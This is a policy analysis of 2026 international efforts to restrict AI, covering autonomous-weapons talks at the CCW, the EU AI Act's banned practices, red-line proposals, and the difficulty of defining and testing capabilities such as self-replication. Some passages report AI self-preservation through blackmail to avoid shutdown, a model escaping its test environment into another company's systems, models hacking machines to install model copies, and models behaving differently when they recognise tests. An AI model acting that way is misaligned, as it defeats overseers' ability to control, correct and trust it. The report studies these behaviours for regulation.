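The review conference ran into trouble before anyone could discuss weapons. International organisations and campaign groups attend CCW meetings as observers, and the European Union has done so since 1995. In recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes how Russia set out to stop this at two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November. (Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.)

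Russia would accept an agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that one delegation would gain powers that belong to the chair. The United States and Britain, which later resisted a binding treaty, also opposed the Russian conditions. Both meetings, which were supposed to review the protocols on mines and on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting an agenda.

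Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on its first day, 16 November. Many international bodies can settle such a question by majority vote, but the CCW by practice decides even procedure by consensus, so one state could keep 127 others from formally starting work. The chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had to cancel some formal meetings, and the delegates kept talking informally.

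Under this solution, observers and several countries that have not joined the convention lost their place in the room. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest. The conference also never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

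Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, at the start of the week, a clear majority supported a draft mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Proposed edits replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol". The CCW is already a framework with protocols attached, and few delegates seemed to know what the new phrase meant.

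Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. The text first called for an ordinary protocol. The next version described an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and a later version dropped that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and it did not specify the instrument's legal force. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

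The table compares the proposals with the result, using the figures that 日本時事新聞 took from the conference documents.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nonbinding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft before the conference | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
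| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument, legal form undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under their mandate, the experts must draft by consensus an instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. The group meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will report to the parties that November. The experts will recommend a legal form for the instrument in their 2028 report, and the parties will then decide whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol.

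The mandate is a small advance on the previous one, which asked only for elements. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that calls the new mandate a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). The deadline comes from treaty supporters' draft, but it applies to a report, which can recommend voluntary guidelines rather than a treaty.

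Diplomats inside the talks told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. This difference affected the mood of the talks more than the outcome. If Russia had dropped every objection, supporters of a treaty would still have faced opposition from the United States, which ruled out a binding result in its paper of 4 November, and from several American allies that agreed with the paper. Russia did change the wording, and the word "negotiate" might have survived without Russian objections.

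### 163 votes and one objection

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's committee on disarmament voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding text by the middle of the review conference.

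The two figures measure different things. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument without requiring it to be binding, so a government could vote for the resolution and still prefer guidelines. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were not among the five states that opposed it, but all four hesitated over a binding protocol three weeks later. The Assembly also includes states that have never joined the CCW, and its resolutions don't oblige states to negotiate.

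If all 98 supporters are parties to the CCW, they make up 77 per cent of its 128 members. Under the two-thirds rule that members of the International Criminal Court can use, 86 votes would have been enough to begin negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so another twenty supporters would not have improved the mandate. Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

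Some supporters now want a country to lead separate treaty talks, as Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

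The objection to leaving the consensus talks is that the countries furthest ahead would not follow. Japan, which wants "effective" rules more than binding ones, holds that all the states with advanced technology must take part. A protocol without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan but not its neighbours. Supporters of leaving can reply that a consensus text may not restrain those neighbours either. But the mines treaty worked among its members partly because anyone could see whether a country had destroyed its stocks. A government that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons might keep the same drones and promise to use them with a person in control, which would be harder to check.

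Timing also makes a separate treaty less likely. Canada and Norway began talks outside the CCW after it had finished its work on a weapon or refused to negotiate, and it has done neither for autonomous weapons. Governments that are unsure about a separate treaty can reasonably say they are waiting for the experts' report in 2028.

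## Which AI uses and capabilities have been listed for prohibition so far?

Scientists, campaigners and UN officials have drawn up several lists of things that AI should never do. The only list of banned AI practices that is binding law in more than one country is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Outside the EU, governments have accepted a duty to consider bans, made political statements about nuclear weapons, and received a growing number of proposals.

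### What the European Union bans

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 prohibits the practices that legislators considered unacceptable. It has applied since February 2025. The maximum fine for violating it is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception | Origin |
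|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions | Only if significant harm results or is likely | Commission, 2021, then widened |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is likely | Commission, 2021, then widened |
| Social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or character | Only if the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Commission, 2021, then extended to companies |
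| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality | Parliament, 2023 |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted collection of images | None | Parliament, 2023 |
| Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety reasons | Parliament, 2023 |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Sorting lawfully acquired data | Parliament, 2023 |
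| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Certain victims, threats and serious crimes | Commission, 2021 |
| Making intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Only realistic depictions | Revision of 2026 |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Lawful police work and safety testing | Revision of 2026 |

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed banning four uses of AI in April 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a longer list, which included bans on all live facial recognition in public places and on emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted the police to keep more of these tools. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks.

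The entries the Parliament added stayed on the list, but most were narrowed. Police and border guards may still use emotion recognition. Police may not use software to judge someone a likely criminal from a personality profile alone, but they may use it to help assess facts that already link that person to a crime.

The governments also kept live facial recognition for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, down from 32 in the Commission's original draft. A country must pass a law allowing such searches, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one in advance, except in an emergency, when the police have 24 hours to request approval. The Act permits searches of recorded footage under looser rules.

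The widest exceptions therefore protect governments' own uses of AI. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights and eight other groups, says that a European company may still develop and export a system it cannot sell in the EU.

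All eight original entries ban uses of AI. Software that reads emotions from faces, for example, is legal when sold for market research but illegal when an employer uses it on staff. A regulator has to find out who is using the software and why, but does not have to measure how well it works.

### How the EU added two entries

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, but it cannot change the list itself. Any change requires a new law, which needs a majority in the Parliament and the votes of at least fifteen of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The law binds even the governments that voted against it, though long-standing opt-outs exempt Ireland and Denmark from some of the policing rules.

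The Act has a second, longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies may sell systems for these uses if the systems meet certain requirements. The Commission can add to this list unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Similarly, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change the schedules that guide inspections far more easily than the text that contains the ban.

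The 2026 revision, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two entries to Article 5. One bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Pressure for a ban arose over "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, and grew after January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, made large numbers of sexualised images of women and children.

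The revision began as a bill to simplify the AI Act, which the Commission presented in November 2025 without the two bans. The Parliament and the Council added them and agreed on the final text on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the bans took effect on 2 December. The process took about a year, compared with nearly four years for the original list and 600 days for adding Novichoks to the chemical schedules.

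The deadline for the rest of the bill helps explain the speed. The bill's main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Governments and companies that wanted the delay needed the law to pass before then, and it entered into force six days before the deadline. The ban on blinding lasers also began as an addition to talks on something else.

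The bans were also drafted so that companies could accept them. The regulation's preamble states that they should not stop anyone from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A company breaks the law by selling a system only if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

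Suppose a company sells a photo editor for online shops, and a customer uploads a colleague's picture and asks for the clothes to be removed. If the editor reliably does this and has no filter, both the company and the customer have broken the law. If the company has installed good filters and the customer gets around them by retraining a downloaded copy of the model, the company has probably complied and only the customer has broken the law.

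The second situation is closer to a limit on capability than anything in the original list, because the regulator has to consider what the system will readily do. But a company can comply by adding safeguards without giving up the capability. The preamble ties adequate safeguards to the state of the art, so companies will have to do more as filters improve, without another amendment. That is an advantage over the missile and software lists, whose fixed descriptions became outdated.

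EDRi and its partners oppose the way legislators added the bans. They argue that legislators should have used the annual review under Article 112, which would have allowed time to consult the people affected. They also think the entry on intimate images is too broad and may lead companies to remove lawful sexual content, and they object that legislators ignored other gaps, such as emotion recognition by the police. The criticism of the route is only partly convincing, because a proposal from the annual review would have needed the same votes in the Parliament and the Council. However, a review might have produced better evidence and a more careful definition. The fast route worked for a harm that was already widespread and that almost nobody defended in public. It would be harder to use against police tools that governments want.

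### Why the Council of Europe's convention has no list

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The convention is also open to countries outside Europe. Under Article 16, each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not name any such uses, so each government decides for itself, much as it does when judging whether a new weapon would break the laws of war.

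In December 2021, the committee that did the preparatory work for the convention recommended a provision for full or partial bans and gave two examples that it said deserved particular attention. One was the use of biometric data to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially where this led to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring that decides who gets access to essential services. The convention's final text includes neither example.

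From early 2023 the drafting group met without campaign groups, so outsiders have to infer why the examples disappeared. The most likely reason is the mix of countries involved. The EU negotiated alongside eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, and the negotiators worked by consensus. The EU was still arguing over its own list until December 2023 and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. The United States had no comparable federal bans. Any common list would have either required the United States to accept prohibitions it had never legislated or been weaker than the EU's. The convention instead requires countries to consider bans, which avoided that choice. Both the United States and the EU signed it in September 2024.

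Governments have been willing to name banned uses in non-binding texts. In 2021 all 193 members of the UN's agency for education, science and culture (UNESCO), including China, approved a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation has no inspections or penalties, and each government can decide that its own programme doesn't count as either.

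### The statement on nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document, but both governments included the point in their separate accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was new.

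The statement rules out one very narrow use of AI, launching missiles without a human decision. It would still allow AI to analyse warning signals, estimate whether an attack is under way or recommend a response, any of which could shape a president's decision in the few minutes available. Neither government offered a way to check the promise, and an outsider could hardly inspect another country's launch procedures.

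Both governments could agree easily because neither is known to have wanted the forbidden system. However, the Soviet Union built a similar system in the 1980s. Known in the West as Dead Hand, it was meant to send launch orders if a nuclear attack killed the leadership, though it reportedly kept a few officers in the launch process.

In late 2025, more than a hundred states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. American policy already required a human decision on nuclear use, so the United States seems to have objected to the resolution's wider wording or to having the Assembly set the terms. The talks between Xi and President Trump that American delegates reported in November 2026 concerned autonomous weapons. That month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told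 the Security Council that only people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe".

### The scientists' red lines

Most proposals for wider bans take the form of red lines. An influential early list came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines, all about what AI systems themselves might do.

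Governments came close to the same idea two months later at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that 27 governments and the EU committed to identifying thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be unacceptable without safeguards. The United States joined, but China did not. The commitment was weaker than a ban because a company could cross a threshold if it had safeguards in place. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was the natural place to present the thresholds, but its final statement contained none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

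The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's opening week. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

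The call did not contain a list, but its organisers separately published eight examples and explained that a red line could limit either what AI systems do or how people use them. The table compares those examples with the Beijing list.

| Proposed red line | Beijing, 2024 | Global Call, 2025 | Use or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Use |
| Killing people with weapons outside meaningful human control | No | Yes | Use |
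| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No | Yes | Use |
| Passing an AI system off as a human being | No | Yes | Use |
| AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Capability |
| AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself | Yes | Yes, if released without control | Capability |
| AI that copies or improves itself without human approval | Yes | Yes | Capability |
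| AI that people cannot shut down | No | Yes | Capability |
| AI that unduly increases its own power | Yes | No | Capability, judged by conduct |
| AI that misleads its designers or regulators about these dangers | Yes | No | Capability |

The Global Call took three of the five Beijing entries and added four uses that diplomats and human rights groups had been discussing for years. This broadened the campaign's coalition, since a government worried about surveillance and a scientist worried about runaway software could both sign the call. It also put very different problems on one list. Banning AI systems from posing as humans mostly requires a label, and the AI Act already obliges companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A ban on self-improvement would restrict how the leading companies do their research.

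Some entries do not fit either category well. The Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power. This rule covers what the system itself does, not the purpose a person uses it for or what it could do. A regulator might learn of a violation only after it had happened.

Existing law comes closer to banning the listed uses than the listed capabilities. The EU has banned social scoring and restricted live facial recognition. For the capabilities in the table, the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including help with making weapons, offensive cyber abilities and self-replication. It does not require them to stop at a fixed point. It is also unclear whether anyone could measure these capabilities reliably enough to ban them.

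### What came of the 2026 deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Global Call asked for. The closest substitute was a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names three areas of consensus, none of which is a prohibition: a predictable regulatory framework, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous standards for evaluating models. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and managing their risks.

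Companies as well as governments endorsed the Paris text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The promise resembles the Global Call's entry on AI that people cannot shut down, but it is voluntary, and governments do not enforce it. CeSIA, which helped run the Global Call, complained that the Paris text was too weak.

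The Global Call's deadline was always unlikely to be met. The CCW's parties took nine months to negotiate the laser protocol, which covered a single weapon with few defenders, nine years after Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject at a Red Cross conference. The Global Call allowed fifteen months for up to eight subjects, including autonomous weapons, which the CCW's parties had already been discussing for more than a decade. An early deadline can still help campaigners by giving them an occasion to ask governments what they have done.

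### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, tried to revive the idea of red lines for AI. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he addressed the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. Türk told the Human Rights Council that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Both examples concern the system's own behaviour. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Developers had seen blackmail in controlled evaluations. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Türk also called for independent verification and planned to write to AI companies.

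Addressing the host countries first is practical because few countries have companies that can build the most advanced models or make the chips that train them. An agreement among those countries could therefore cover most of the activity. CFC production was similarly concentrated, which helped the ozone treaty, but DuPont had a substitute for CFCs to sell, and no AI company has an obvious substitute for a more capable model.

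On 21 September Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that proposes controls rather than bans. It states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and it asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

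Under this proposal, crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting where governments could decide on a ban, a pause or nothing. This is easier to accept than a red line because no state has to promise in advance to stop anything. But it leaves the hardest decision until after a company has built the dangerous system, when the company's host country has the most to lose by restraining it.

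The call launched with 22 signatories, two of them Finnish, from twenty countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives 22 by 24 September. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed at launch, including the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

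Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign and research group, went further and called for licences, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. The main example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors better. The institute's policy director made a similar demand. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that Türk had also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers know how to make it safe. Neither asked for a permanent stop, so the entry they propose is closer to a moratorium than to a ban.

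In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected the whole approach, refusing to accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage AI and to watch it closely. But the next day, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Their companies had also proposed on-site inspectors for their own systems, so the American objection is not simply a defence of what American companies ask for. The government wants to keep its lead and make its own rules, and it could still accept voluntary measures or a narrow understanding with China.

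In November, Guterres set a new deadline, calling for an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Its main elements are common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. The only ban it proposes is on autonomous weapons, for which Guterres again requested a binding treaty. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

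Many other governments worry at least as much about being left behind. At the General Assembly, Macron said that France intended to join the race to build frontier models and that every region should have its own. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned that AI could deepen inequality. To such countries, a ban on a capability that only a few companies have could look like a way to preserve those companies' lead. In 1925, smaller states raised a similar objection to a proposed ban on trading poison gas. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal tries to address this concern by promising not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

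China has supported international rules in general terms since its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which says that AI should always remain under human control and that the UN should have a central role. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. These texts list no forbidden capabilities, and China also uses them to criticise US technology restrictions on it. Still, China is less hostile to binding limits than Trump is. It accepted UNESCO's wording on surveillance and the statement on nuclear launch, and scientists who advise its government signed the Beijing red lines. China has not had to show how much it would give up, because the United States has refused to negotiate a global agreement.

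## Can an AI capability be defined and checked as a banned weapon can?

The Beijing scientists' statement and the Global Call both sought to rule out AI systems that copy themselves without human approval, but neither is worded as a legal clause. An operator can switch off a system on its own servers but may be unable to switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, and that copy could make more copies.

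The blinding laser protocol is a natural model for a draft, since it bans one kind of laser by the purpose of its design and leaves the rest alone. In the same form, the clause might read:

> No party shall use, or transfer to anyone, an AI system specifically designed, as its sole function or as one of its functions, to copy itself to other computers without permission.

### Where the laser wording fails

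The phrase "specifically designed" suited laser weapons because a weapon has a specification and often a sales sheet, such as the one in which Norinco advertised that its laser could injure eyes. Developers train a general-purpose AI model on a wide range of text and tasks, then sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and students. No specification lists self-copying as a function, so a ban on models "specifically designed" to copy themselves would cover none of the leading ones. The ban would affect only people who deliberately built a self-spreading program, and most countries can already prosecute them for computer crime.

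Some leading models have acquired much of the ability to self-replicate anyway. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and leave a working copy of a model running there. They did not train any model for the task. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The test machines had no real defences, so success against a well-protected company would be rarer. The improvement probably came from general progress in programming and in completing long tasks, skills that customers pay for.

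"Copy itself" is ambiguous. The Claude models in these tests could not reach their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Anthropic keeps them on its own servers. They installed Qwen instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Strictly, no Claude model copied itself, though an uncontrolled copy of Qwen could cause much the same trouble. *SOCK* (2025), which presents a standard test of the ability, counts any "separate, running copy with equivalent functionality on an accessible device". By that definition, eight models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, but the definition also covers a copy on the same machine, which is far easier to make and far less dangerous.

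The boundaries of an "AI system" are also unclear. A model usually works through software that lets it run programs and use websites. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best such software raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40 per cent. A model might therefore be lawful when its developer sells it but gain the banned capability when a customer connects it to better software.

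The phrase "without permission" describes the circumstances of the copying, not the system. Companies that run popular models start new copies on other computers all day as demand changes, and engineers routinely move model files between servers. An AI system that does this work for them needs most of the same skills as one that spreads without consent. The remaining skill is breaking into computers, which security testers also need. Governments ran into the same overlap when they tried to list intrusion software for export control.

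### Three possible repairs

Governments could instead ban using an AI system to install a copy of a model on a computer without the owner's consent. Like any ban on a use, this would apply only after the act. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations typically need ten days to notice an intruder. Also, if a model breaks out of a test by itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, no user has broken the rule. Governments could add a duty on developers to take "all feasible precautions", as the laser protocol does, but they would disagree about what is feasible.

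A general-purpose criterion would ban every system with the ability unless its owner intended it for permitted purposes, such as security research or managing servers. Inspectors cannot infer the purpose from the quantity, as they can with chemicals, because a security laboratory and an attacker each need only one copy of a model. A general-purpose model also has so many lawful uses that every developer could name one.

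Negotiators could base a ban on safeguards instead of quantity, as the EU did for systems that produce intimate images. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. Safeguards are harder to maintain on downloadable models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into them, and developers cannot repair copies that people already have. A strict safeguards rule would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model with the prohibited capability. This would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on downloadable models.

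The remaining option is to measure what a system does and ignore its purpose. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach for weapons in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They propose closer oversight of weapons that both depend on AI methods with known risks and help to choose targets, instead of relying on labels such as "full autonomy". A ban would need a more precise limit, such as a maximum score on an agreed test. This limit would keep lawful users from having the system too, and it would depend entirely on the test.

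### How capability tests work

Several AI companies have written thresholds of this kind into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, then test for them. To find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, testers might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how well the two groups do.

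To test whether an AI model can copy itself, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides the task into parts, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or renting a cloud company's computers. In early 2023 the best model succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts on a set of 11 tests. By summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tests are simplified, and some use imitations of outside services.

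The UK AI Security Institute interprets the results cautiously. A model that cannot do the parts of a task probably cannot do the whole task, but one that can do every part might still fail at the whole. The tests can therefore support a decision not to act against a model, but they are much weaker evidence that a company has broken a ban.

Testing the whole task at once gives better evidence, but the score depends on whether testers count the runs in which a model refused to take part. The table uses the results of Air and colleagues and adds a column that includes those runs.

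| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |

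Under a treaty banning models that succeed more than 25 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 would be illegal if refusals were left out and legal if they were included. Leaving them out makes sense for judging what the model can do, because somebody may find a way around them, while including them makes sense for judging what an ordinary user would get. The measurement is also imprecise, since with only 36 attempts a measured rate of 33 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. More runs would narrow the range, but governments would still have to agree on whether to include refusals, and on the test machines and the supporting software.

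A test can also miss an ability altogether. The testers may use weaker software than a determined user would, or stop before finding the instructions that bring the ability out. Customers may combine the model with tools that did not exist when it was tested. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Most standard tests also stop distinguishing between models within years or even months, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so a treaty that named one would soon need amending.

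Some thresholds are even harder to measure because they concern how a whole company works. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated one day earlier stated that the model itself had probably not met it. The two judgements are compatible, but an inspector would need to see the company's research plans to confirm them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

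Companies can also drop their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Both companies made these changes while models were getting better at the task. A treaty would make thresholds harder to delete, but also harder to correct if they were badly chosen.

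### Compute thresholds date quickly

Testers can measure a model's abilities only after a developer has built it, so a rule meant to stop the developer from building it needs something that can be counted beforehand. Governments have used a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations, or operations, in a model's training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful models, uses 10^26. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties rather than a ban, but several proposed treaties would prohibit training above such a threshold.

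A compute threshold goes out of date faster than a list of named chemicals or missiles, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 x 10^25 a year later and about 3 x 10^24 a year after that. The computing needed would fall about nineteenfold in the 600 days it took to add the Novichoks to the chemical schedules.

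In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The computing threshold in California's SB 53 would therefore have missed them. The law's coverage was already a political issue. The state had found that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), and OpenAI, which had opposed the law, had then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

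Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs for its failure to cover the incident. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, he says that the company has recommended 10^25 instead since June. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so this change would probably bring more Claude models than rival models under regulation. The lower threshold alone might not have brought the incident under the law, because SB 53 defines a reportable incident partly by the harm it causes. If Ho and colleagues are right, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

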